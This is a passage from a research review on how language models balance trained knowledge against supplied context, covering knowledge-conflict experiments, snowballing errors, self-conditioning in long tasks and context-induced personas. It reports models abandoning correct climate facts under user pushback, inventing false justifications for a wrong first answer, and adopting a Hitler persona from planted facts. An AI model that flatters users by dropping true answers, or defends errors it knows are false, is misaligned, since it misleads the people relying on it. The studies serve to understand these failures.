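Jeripity Venkata argues that such findings seem to conflict because the experiments put models in different situations. When a model is given a single passage and a question, the outcome depends mainly on the quality of the passage. When it has already answered and then receives a passage that contradicts its answer, the outcome depends on how well it learned the fact. When the instructions specify which source to use, they largely override both factors.

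To test this, Jeripity Venkata put 450 questions, many of them about films and books, to five models. The contrary evidence was one confidently worded sentence with a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. For the last column of the table, Jeripity Venkata ran a follow-up with 100 questions, telling the model in the prompt to use its own knowledge and warning it that the document might contain errors.

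| Model | Followed the false sentence when it came alone | After the model had given its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The first column counts against the view that priors routinely override evidence. Claude followed the false sentence for 98.7% of the best-known facts, so even there e was nearly always much larger than a. The last column shows that e depends on the instructions as well as the evidence. Claude could follow the same sentence almost every time or almost never, depending on the instructions about it.

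The middle column is one of the few results here that bear on k. If a model's own text had no effect, its earlier answer should not have protected it from the false sentence, but four of the five models became clearly more resistant. If we treat each rate as a single probability, Claude's rate changed by about 3 in log-odds, twice the k in the self-sustaining setting of the earlier illustration.

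However, the comparison is confounded because the prompt in the second condition also announced that a new source disagreed, which alone could make a model more sceptical. In an intermediate condition, the user only reported what the model had said before, and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. This suggests that an answer has more influence when it appears in the model's own turn than when the user reports it, but the wording of the two prompts also differed in other ways. Jeripity Venkata attributes the added resistance to trained knowledge, but it could equally come from the model's own text acting as evidence, as the first view holds.

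Knowledge did matter in this condition. Claude gave up its answer on 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects but 71.7% of those about famous ones. Models tend to be right about famous subjects, which means many of the answers they kept were true. In the intermediate condition, Llama switched its answer on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong but only 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference. Nothing in this experiment suggests that models are less likely to give up false answers than true ones.

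A strong prior for a falsehood is more likely when a fact was true during training and has since changed. Augenstein's keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025) describes experiments in which her group gave models altered passages about facts that never change, facts that change over time and matters of dispute. The models accepted altered passages about unchanging facts more readily, and facts that change regularly were the hardest to update. Models should do the opposite, because new information about a changeable fact is more likely to be correct. This pattern would help explain why the current year is a difficult case. Augenstein adds that sharp conflicts are rare in the text that real search systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject what they are given.

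### What tips the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, looked for factors that predict whether a model will answer from memory or from the prompt. They tested 31 models with public weights, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, on prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Other questions covered athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, company founders and company headquarters. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 24% of the time, from 7% for company founders to 58% for official languages.

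Larger models gave the memorised answer more often on all six kinds of question, partly because the small ones had never learned many of the facts. How often a country appears in ordinary text, a rough measure of how well models have learned about it, helped predict the outcome in 17 of the 31 models but had no effect in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model with enough training data may learn even rare facts well.

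Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, a family from the French company Mistral. In the Reasoning versions of the same family, it lowered the share by 5 points. Post-training can therefore make a model either more or less open to evidence in its first answer. (Phan's claim that post-training closes the way back concerns what happens after that answer.)

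Changing the content of the passage had a more predictable effect. When the researchers replaced the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the answer in the prompt rose in all 31 models, typically by 19 points. This supports Jeripity Venkata's explanation for the older disagreements, which was based on a comparison of earlier studies.

The phrasing of the question had the largest effect. It could shift the share of memorised answers by up to 95 points in a single model (the paper's abstract gives 80). One of the phrasings that produced this gap was "Of course, the capital of Poland is", which the model had to complete. So a and e depend on the prompt as well as the model. In this experiment "Of course" was part of the prompt, but a model could easily begin its own answer that way. If those two words can change the outcome when a researcher supplies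 them, they may also change it when the model writes them, in which case the outcome was not fully settled before the writing began.

### Irrelevant text and lost knowledge

A passage can interfere with a model's knowledge without contradicting it. Jeripity Venkata describes a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but fails to after being given an unrelated passage about medieval poetry, and writes that models disregard their trained answer in over 60% of such cases. That figure comes from *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024), where it applies only to scientific knowledge and covers passages that complement or contradict what a model knows as well as irrelevant ones.

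Cheng and colleagues selected questions on single facts that each model could answer, added one to four irrelevant documents, and asked again in multiple-choice form with "unknown" as an option. They told the models to combine the documents with their own knowledge. GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time and Llama 3.1-70B 55%, but the reasoning model o1 only 6%. Much of the lost knowledge was therefore abstention rather than a switch to a false answer.

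Firmer instructions recovered most of it. When the prompt told GPT-4o to rely on its own knowledge, its rate of "unknown" answers fell to 13%. Also requiring it to write that knowledge down first cut the rate to 0.5%. If the outcome were settled during reading, writing the knowledge down should add little. But the model also read that extra instruction before it wrote anything, so we can't attribute the further drop to the writing alone.

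The opposite instruction can make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to answer with no facts supplied. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answers, they scored 0.299 under a permissive prompt and 0.035 when told to use only the supplied facts. In the second case, they were following an instruction that left them nothing to answer from. According to the paper, this situation arises in tests and not in a working search system.

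Search can also make a model fail on questions it would have answered correctly without searching. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls the share of correct answers lost in this way the parametric suppression rate. It reports that some models often discard correct knowledge in favour of misleading search results, while others seldom do.

Unrelated text can strengthen the prior as well as weaken it, however. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement about a capital and the question. In one older model, Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, it lowered that share by as much as 28 and 39 points respectively. These results show that what a model reads can change its answer before it has written anything, though they don't resemble lock-in.

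### When a familiar meaning wins

A model may have good reason to ignore what a document says about the capital of Poland, because the document could be wrong, but a definition that applies only within one document can't be wrong in the same way. If a contract gives a word an unusual meaning, the usual meaning is irrelevant there, and a model that uses it anyway has failed to set its prior aside.

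Strong models rarely fail to follow a new definition when it is clear. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%.

The failures that remain can be quite plain. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 30 digital logic problems. Normally, AB means "A and B", and A + B means "A or B". One problem redefined AB to mean A + B and asked the models to simplify AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, the expression is always true. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the ordinary meaning and answered B. Claude Haiku 4.5 got this problem right but rejected another problem's definition of a NAND gate in favour of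 the textbook one. On problems of this type, the three models scored 86%, 86% and 71%, which correspond to one or two errors each on seven problems. These errors show that such failures happen, but there are too few to rank the models.

A familiar meaning can also have an influence when the model answers correctly. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop test, in which people are slow to name the colour of ink when the word itself names a different colour. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The definition makes "forest" the right answer, while the familiar meaning suggests "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". Wang measured the margin

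S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

and defined interference as the margin in the control minus the margin in the conflict. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, S was 16.78 in the control with "class" and 8.03 in the conflict. The familiar meaning of "doctor" thus cut the odds in favour of "forest" from about 19 million to one to about 3,000 to one. "Forest" still won easily, and someone who saw only the answer would not have noticed any interference.

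All 11 models in the study showed interference, averaging between 1.31 and 2.71 units of log-odds. It was generally larger where the model more strongly preferred the familiar word without any definition, as the second view predicts, although this did not hold when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one. Wang measured only about 0.11 extra units of interference for each extra unit of preference. The increase would be about one unit if the prior and the definition simply added up, as a and e do in the illustration, so a definition seems to cancel most of the prior instead of merely outweighing it. Interference was also weaker in larger models, although they relied more on memory in the test with capitals. One possible reason is that larger models are better both at remembering facts and at recognising when a prompt sets a rule rather than making a factual claim.

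### Altered riddles and altered pictures

The prior is much more likely to determine the answer when the prompt looks familiar and nothing in it draws attention to the change. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 such riddles so that the obvious answer was correct. Their cowboy leaves on Monday, three days after Friday, so a model that still mentions a horse is answering the original riddle.

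Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each item ten times. They were right on 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% right, than on the originals, with 50.5%. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, they had looked for a trick that was no longer there. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least affected.

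Two features of this study favour the second view. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation and did not use extended reasoning, so the models wrote little text that could have misled them. The researchers also tested how much of each original riddle a model could recite from its opening words. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version, which is the pattern a large *a* should produce.

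Similar tests have used pictures. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asks models to count the legs in images of 91 familiar animals with an extra leg, such as a three-legged bird. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and the other with the number of some part changed, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models chose the right number for 91.6% of the normal pictures but only 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

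In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number for the object. Poor counting can't explain most of these errors, because a model that simply miscounted would give a variety of wrong numbers. The models gave the usual number far more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the models give the usual number because they recognise the object in the picture.

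The main test was multiple choice with reasoning switched off, so the models' own reasoning text could not have led them to these answers. The researchers also let four of the models reason at length before answering. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points, whereas it should have fallen if each sentence of reasoning entrenched the first impression. The gain was small compared with the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures, and a warning that some images had been altered helped about as much. For this kind of error, the outcome seems to depend mostly on how the model processes the picture, and the text it writes seems to do little to entrench or correct the error.

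### Errors that return and errors that vary

Wu and Xiao also tested whether errors return in new conversations. Their questions depend on a special meaning of a word but omit its definition. In one example, a contract defines "Trademarks" as the names on an attached list, and a separate clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause may wrongly conclude that the duty covers similar names too. Nothing in the prompt contradicts the usual meaning, so there is no knowledge conflict, and the experiment shows how stable a prior is when unopposed.

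DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 761 questions about an invented vocabulary and got 229 wrong. The researchers then drew ten more answers to each question at a temperature of 1. All ten repeated the original error in 93 of the 229 cases (41%). Taking the most common of the ten answers still left 142 wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent. A chance slip while writing would not recur across samples, let alone across models from different companies, so these errors must come largely from the questions and from what the models have learned.

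A feedback loop can't explain why the same error appears in all ten samples, because each sample starts without the text of the others. The model's prior is the obvious candidate for the cause.

The other 136 errors did not recur in every sample. Some of them may still reflect a strong prior, because an answer with a probability of 90% appears in all ten samples only 35% of the time. But in 87 of the 229 cases the most common answer was correct, which suggests that the right and wrong answers were close in probability and that a small change could have determined which one the model gave.

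A further test hints that a model's own words can be such a change. Wu and Xiao had DeepSeek explain each term from its own knowledge and then answer the question with that explanation in the prompt. Accuracy hardly moved, from 69.9% to 70.8%, but the explanations corrected 86 errors and turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones. They contained nothing that the model didn't already know, so on the second view they should have changed little. Some of the changes are probably noise, since almost any added text can tip a close question. (The actual definition raised accuracy to 96.6%.)

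The second view is weakest on close questions. It can explain why the same prompt sometimes produces the truth and sometimes a falsehood, because when a and e nearly balance, the answer depends on the random draw. But if k is zero, the model makes a fresh draw each time the question comes up. If both answers are equally likely, five answers in a row would all agree in only about 6% of conversations, and the model would contradict itself in the rest.

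If some conversations instead stay with the truth and others with the falsehood, despite having the same prompt and user messages, the model's own text must be making it repeat its first answer. Wu and Xiao's ten samples were separate answers to a single question, so they show that the first answer can vary, but not whether later answers in the same conversation would follow it.

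## Third view: models usually recover, and often give way too easily

According to the third view, a false sentence has little effect on what a model writes next. The model usually recovers from the error, and when a user objects, it is more likely to abandon a true answer than to keep a false one. This means k is small in the opening illustration. The evidence that models recover is mostly old and concerns the quality of their prose more than its truth. The evidence that they give way to users is recent and much stronger, although most of it comes from experiments in which the user was wrong.

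### The argument that errors multiply

During basic training, a model predicts each token in a passage that a person wrote. Even if it gets one token wrong, it predicts the next from the original text, a method called teacher forcing. When the model answers a question, it has to continue its own text, mistakes included. A model that has seen only human text might write well only when it continues human text, so one odd token would lead to odder ones and the answer would steadily get worse. Researchers call this worry exposure bias.

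A well-known formula puts numbers on this worry. If each token has a chance ε of being wrong, an answer of N tokens contains no errors with probability

(1 − ε)ᴺ

(The usual form is (1 − e)ⁿ, but e and n have other meanings in the opening illustration.) With an error rate of 1% per token, about 37% of 100-token answers would contain no errors, but only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens.

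The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion that long answers must fail depends on two assumptions. The first is that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. In practice, the risk is concentrated in a few tokens. In the invented sentence about a study "published in 2019", nearly all the uncertainty was in the year, and a longer answer doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more such tokens.

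The other assumption is that nothing can undo an error. Suppose instead that a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each token. The chance that it is on track after N tokens is then

r/(ε + r) + [ε/(ε + r)] × (1 − ε − r)ᴺ

If r is zero, this reduces to the original formula. If ε is 1% and r is 10%, the chance levels off at 91%, however long the answer is.

The formula doesn't support the first view either, although both predict trouble after a first error. Under self-stabilisation, errors are not independent. The formula also counts an answer as lost after its first error, so it assumes that errors are permanent and can't be used as evidence that they are.

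### Recovery from a bad beginning

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether models' output gets worse when they continue their own text. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles and had them continue genuine text, text the model had written, genuine text with its words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulate, a model should do clearly worse with its own text than with genuine text, and should produce gibberish after shuffled words.

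He et al. found that a model's continuations were almost no worse when it continued its own text instead of genuine text. They divided the score for continuations of genuine text by the score for continuations of the model's own text, so a ratio of 1 means no harm. On five automatic measures, with beginnings of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 for their main model. Human raters, who did not know which beginning the model had continued, gave the two kinds of continuation 3.61 and 3.59 out of 5 at the longest length. Shuffled beginnings did more damage, with ratios of up to 1.10, but the damage shrank as the model kept writing, which He et al. call self-recovery.

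The recovery, however, was in the quality of the prose. In one sample, the model continued its own biography of an air force officer, Frank Headlam, and wrote that he flew Japanese Zero fighters "in large numbers" just after the war. The sentence reads like Wikipedia, and the automatic measures compare wording and variety with those of real articles, so they don't measure whether it is true.

Unlike shuffled words, a false statement also looks normal. He et al. suggest that a model's own text stays within its "comfort zone", which would explain why the quality holds up. But if a false sentence looks as ordinary to the model as any other, nothing in the wording prompts a correction. The argument that models treat their own words as testimony predicts this combination of fluent prose and a random guess that the model later treats as fact. The experiment is therefore evidence against steady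 decay, but the first view doesn't require steady decay. He et al. also point out that a model that ignored all earlier text would pass their test.

Reasoning models provide a better example of recovery. In the o1 sample described earlier, the model stopped to compute a quantity instead of inventing it. When developers reward correct final answers, they also reward the changes in approach that lead to them, so this training should raise r.

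### Giving way to a user

In a conversation, the user's objections are part of the supplied context, and models often treat them as strong evidence. UNESCO and University College London tested this for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented at the UN climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. None of the models fully resisted, and some agreed with falsehoods, such as that something other than carbon dioxide is the chief cause of climate change. Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

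About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. If accuracy fell by 33 points, roughly 26 answers in every 100 changed at the first objection and 7 more under later pressure, so most of the correct answers probably never changed, even in response to fabricated evidence. The answers that were easiest to change had already changed by the later rounds, so the smaller number of changes there doesn't show that fabricated evidence is weak.

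These results limit how large k can be. Each model's prior favoured the correct answer, and the model had already written that answer in the conversation. A bare objection still outweighed both in perhaps a quarter of cases, which would be surprising if writing an answer reliably entrenched it. A model may still rely heavily on its own statements until somebody objects, and then discount them. In that case k would be large in an undisturbed answer and small in an argument, and only its value in an argument matters for lock-in.

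A model can give way even when the user doesn't argue. In a test described in Stuff (2026), a model first generated true and false statements about a film or book, then tried to verify them in a separate interaction. Researchers then casually mentioned false details, for example by saying how much they loved a scene that did not exist. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already identified as false.

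University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) describes longer conversations with seven models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, all now old. All seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics, as expected if a weak prior is easier to overturn. Some models swung back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within a conversation, which the researchers call "reverberation". A small k with a and e nearly in balance would produce such swings, whereas with a large k each acceptance would have made the next more likely and the swings should have died out.

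Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. But a model that can only accept or reject a statement would also score 100% if it reversed its answer whenever someone asked again. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four, was also the most persuadable of the seven, although that ranking depends heavily on sarcastic replies that the researchers could not reliably interpret. To separate correction from compliance, researchers would have to challenge right and wrong answers in the same way and compare how often each changes.

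### Which wording works

Some ways of stating a falsehood persuade models more than others. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 facts, replaced each correct answer with a false one, and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. After a statement that London is the capital of France, a model counted as persuaded only if it said that London was the capital and that Paris was not. The score is the number of persuaded answers divided by the number that followed either the statement or the model's prior. It equals 1 minus the memorisation ratio used by Longpre's team.

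Across 16 models with public weights, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive ways to phrase a claim. So were appeals to authority, a formal tone and the tone people use with small children ("Okay sweetie"). Hedged claims and second-hand beliefs ("My brother believes") were among the least persuasive. Trusting an encyclopaedia more than someone's brother is reasonable, but a command or a soothing tone adds no evidence.

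Part of the effect may be obedience rather than belief, because a model can treat "Remember that" as an instruction about how to answer, and Jeripity Venkata's experiment showed how much such instructions matter. Statements beginning with "Suppose" also ranked high, and going along with a supposition isn't a mistake.

Larger models generally followed the false statements less than smaller ones, and post-trained models less than base models. In one exception, the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1% more than its base version. Post-training may still teach models to agree with users, although the general pattern seems to conflict with that idea. Du and colleagues presented the falsehood before the model had answered, and a model could learn to resist a false premise but also learn to back down when a user is dissatisfied with its answer.

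### Conversation, reading and research

A model's position can also shift over a long session. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a long task. In some tasks, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them about a moral dilemma or a safety question. In others, they read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched political and historical figures on the web. The table gives the share of stated positions that changed, for the four models that did all four tasks.

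| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

All four models changed position more often after a conversation than after reading. This doesn't establish that conversation moves models more than documents do, because the questions were different. The reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions about politics, such as gun control. A persuader also argued about the same question that the researchers would repeat, while a book of political philosophy might be only indirectly relevant to gun control. None of these questions had a factual answer that a document could settle, so a change of position wasn't necessarily an error.

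The debates are hard to reconcile with the first view, because the models wrote speech after speech for their side and often changed position anyway. In the debates that Phan cites, however, models grew more confident of winning as they went on. Both findings can be true, since a debater can expect to win without believing its case. If a model had to argue against its own first answer, its speeches may even have helped change its position.

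AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Jiayi Geng, adds that more capable models often shifted more, possibly because they absorb more of what they read. It also notes that a model's behaviour can differ from its stated position. After doing research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its choices in tasks where each option implied a position. A verbal concession is therefore weak evidence that a model has abandoned a false belief, since the model might agree that a date is wrong and still use it in the next step.

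### How much context it takes

Enough context can overturn even a strong prior, such as a post-trained assistant's tendency to describe itself as an AI. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt containing short questions and answers, each harmless on its own but all matching Adolf Hitler's biography. One answer gave a birthplace in Austria near the German border. The researchers then asked the model for its name, birthplace and similar details. After about six facts, half its answers matched Hitler, and after 15 nearly all did. The share of matching answers rose slowly with the first few facts, then steeply, and then levelled off.

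An equation from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fits this curve well. It gives the log-odds that the model will act on a particular concept, such as a persona:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ sets how much they count. A value of α between 0 and 1 makes each further example count for less than the one before. The term a·m stands for activation steering, in which researchers push the model's internal values in a direction associated with the concept. The strength of the push is m, and a converts it into log-odds. (In the opening illustration, a was the prior.)

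With no steering and the invented values b = −3, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the probability that the model adopts the persona starts at 5%, then rises to 18% after one example, 50% after four, 82% after nine and 95% after sixteen. The log-odds never jump, but the probability follows an S shape because a given change in log-odds alters it most when the two outcomes are about equally likely. A model's output can therefore change suddenly even if nothing inside the model does.

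Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes as likely as not. Without steering, this is

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the values above, N* is 4 examples. If the prior against the persona is twice as strong (b = −6), N* rises to 16. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of questions about personality and outlook, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. On data left out of the fitting, the equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

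The equation and the opening illustration both add influences in log-odds, but the illustration gives every false assertion the same weight k. If repeated assertions lost weight as they do in the equation with α = 0.5, the self-sustaining setting would reach 75% after two false assertions instead of 88%. The loop would still exist, but most of the increase would come from the first assertion.

These experiments don't show that outside evidence can overturn what a model has written, because the text the researchers supplied looks like the model's own earlier answers. Bigelow and colleagues formatted their examples as exchanges between a user and an assistant, with the assistant's replies already filled in. Berczi and colleagues wrote their biographical answers in the first person. The S-curve therefore shows context overturning a strong prior, which fits the third view, but it also shows earlier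 answers in the model's voice producing more of the same, which fits the first. The equation can't separate the two influences, because N counts every example alike and all the examples point the same way.

Context doesn't always change a model's persona, either. Berczi and colleagues found almost no change with up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, perhaps because such facts don't point to one familiar character. They also trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled the prompt with an ordinary AI assistant's answers. After two passes through the training data, these answers undid 68% of the harm to the model's replies on unrelated questions, but after five passes they undid only 14%. The persona that most resisted contrary context was thus one that training had instilled, as the second view would predict.

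### Insistence and evidence

The climate results are hard to reconcile with lock-in as a general rule. If models usually kept to whatever they had written, users could not so easily talk them out of basic climate science. But most studies of pressure challenge a true answer with a false claim. They show that models can give way too easily, but reveal little about how a model responds to correct evidence when it is wrong.

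The weight of evidence, e, also depends on who or what provides it. A model trained on human approval might give a lot of weight to a user's displeasure and little to a document. It would then abandon a true answer when a user insisted, but could still lock into a false one when shown an accurate article. The Gemini 3 case doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since the model kept its answer despite both Karpathy's insistence and the articles he showed it, and changed it only after searching the web.

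Lock-in could also begin when a model gives way, because its acceptance of a user's false claim becomes part of its own text. If k is large enough, the model may then defend the user's error against the next accurate document, and a reader who saw only that defence would think the model was simply stubborn. The models that swung back and forth in the Arizona conversations did not hold to their concessions, but those conversations tested them with repeated claims and arguments, not with documents that proved the concessions wrong.

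## Do a model's own errors cause more errors?

The three views disagree about k, the weight that each of a model's own assertions adds to the next. To measure it, researchers change what a model appears to have said, keep everything else the same and compare the answers that follow. Most of these experiments point to a k above zero, but they don't all measure the same thing. A model that has misdated a study might repeat the wrong date, invent details to support it, or become less accurate about other studies. Lock-in is the persistence of one particular falsehood, so lower accuracy about other studies would not count.

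### A wrong first word

The effect is usually called snowballing, after an early experiment by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights. These questions take several steps to work out, but over 95% of the time the models began with "yes" or "no", before taking any of those steps. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%.

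After a wrong answer, the models always went on to justify it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9685). In a new conversation, it answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677. When Zhang and colleagues checked the false claims from all three sets this way, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The models had written many false statements that they could identify as false, apparently to stay consistent with their first word.

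The flight questions come closest to lock-in. The prompt listed every flight, yet the models still defended a wrong "yes" with flights that were not on the list. However, nobody replaced the first word with the correct one to see whether the false claims disappeared. The experiments instead compare writing a claim in an explanation with judging it separately, and judging is the easier task. For the prime numbers, the wrong answer began with "no" and the correct reply to every check was also "no", so a general leaning towards "no" could have produced both responses. That leaning can't explain the flight results, where the model said "yes" to the question and "no" to the check.

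Asking the models to think step by step made them give their answer at the end instead of in the first word, and this removed most of the errors. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10% of the prime questions and at most 30% of the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a claim that it could recognise as false when shown it separately. In these answers, a mistake in an early step led to later errors, as the wrong first word had before.

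In another test of GPT-3.5, the experimenter planted the errors directly, writing up to ten wrong answers into the conversation as if the model had given them. The model then had to answer new, easy either-or questions, such as whether apples are red or blue. With most prompts, one or two planted errors made little difference, but after ten the model got about 70% of the new questions wrong. When it was instructed to be consistent with its earlier answers, it got more than 90% wrong after only four. Because the planted errors were answers to other questions, the model had picked up a habit of answering wrongly rather than a belief in any one falsehood.

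### Errors in a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect over much longer conversations. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They scored each addition separately, so a total that was wrong only because of an earlier error did not count as a new error.

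Accuracy fell as the conversations went on, but this alone is weak evidence about k. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, was almost perfect on the first turn but had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would fall to 50% only after about 69 turns (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99). Its accuracy must therefore have dropped early, even in conversations that contained no errors yet. The cause may be the growing length of the text, or that the first turn is easier because it only requires adding a number to zero.

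To isolate the effect of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was always the same length, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors. The models were less accurate when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models were no less affected. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so they coped well with length. But they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that both results arise because larger models are better at working out what kind of text they are in and continuing it, which would also make them more likely to continue a history full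 of wrong sums with more wrong sums.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier total was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

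Other results favour the second explanation. Ordinary prompts to reason step by step did not remove the effect, and instructions to check earlier totals gave mixed results. But Gemma 3 12B, which does not reason in this way, stayed accurate for longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns. So the Qwen3 models may have avoided the effect because they did not use their earlier answers, rather than because they detected errors in them. A model has no such protection within a single stretch of reasoning, because the sentence it has just written stays in its context.

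Sinha and colleagues also looked for the pattern in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. By their estimate, something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. Typically, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. But an agent may also repeat an action because it has no better idea, and we can't tell from the failed runs what it would have done with a clean history.

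### Wrong drafts

A worked solution gives a model much more to follow than an earlier answer in the running total, which is only a number. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with one or two wrong solutions. The researchers prompted the models to check each solution step by step and then write a correct one. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, so that the errors would be plausible. The table gives the share of correct answers for six of the models, averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems (60 problems in all).

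| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The two proprietary models lost very little accuracy, while the open models lost a lot. A second wrong draft did little further damage in mathematics but much more on general-knowledge questions, which the researchers gave only to the open models. On those questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 71% to 41% with one wrong draft and to 22% with two, perhaps because two drafts that agree look like confirmation.

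Qwen3-32B reasoned at length in this experiment, and reasoning had made Qwen3 models immune to wrong running totals. The results probably differ because the Qwen3 models could ignore their earlier totals, whereas the prompt in this experiment required models to go through the draft. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model from earlier errors as long as the model doesn't reason about those errors.

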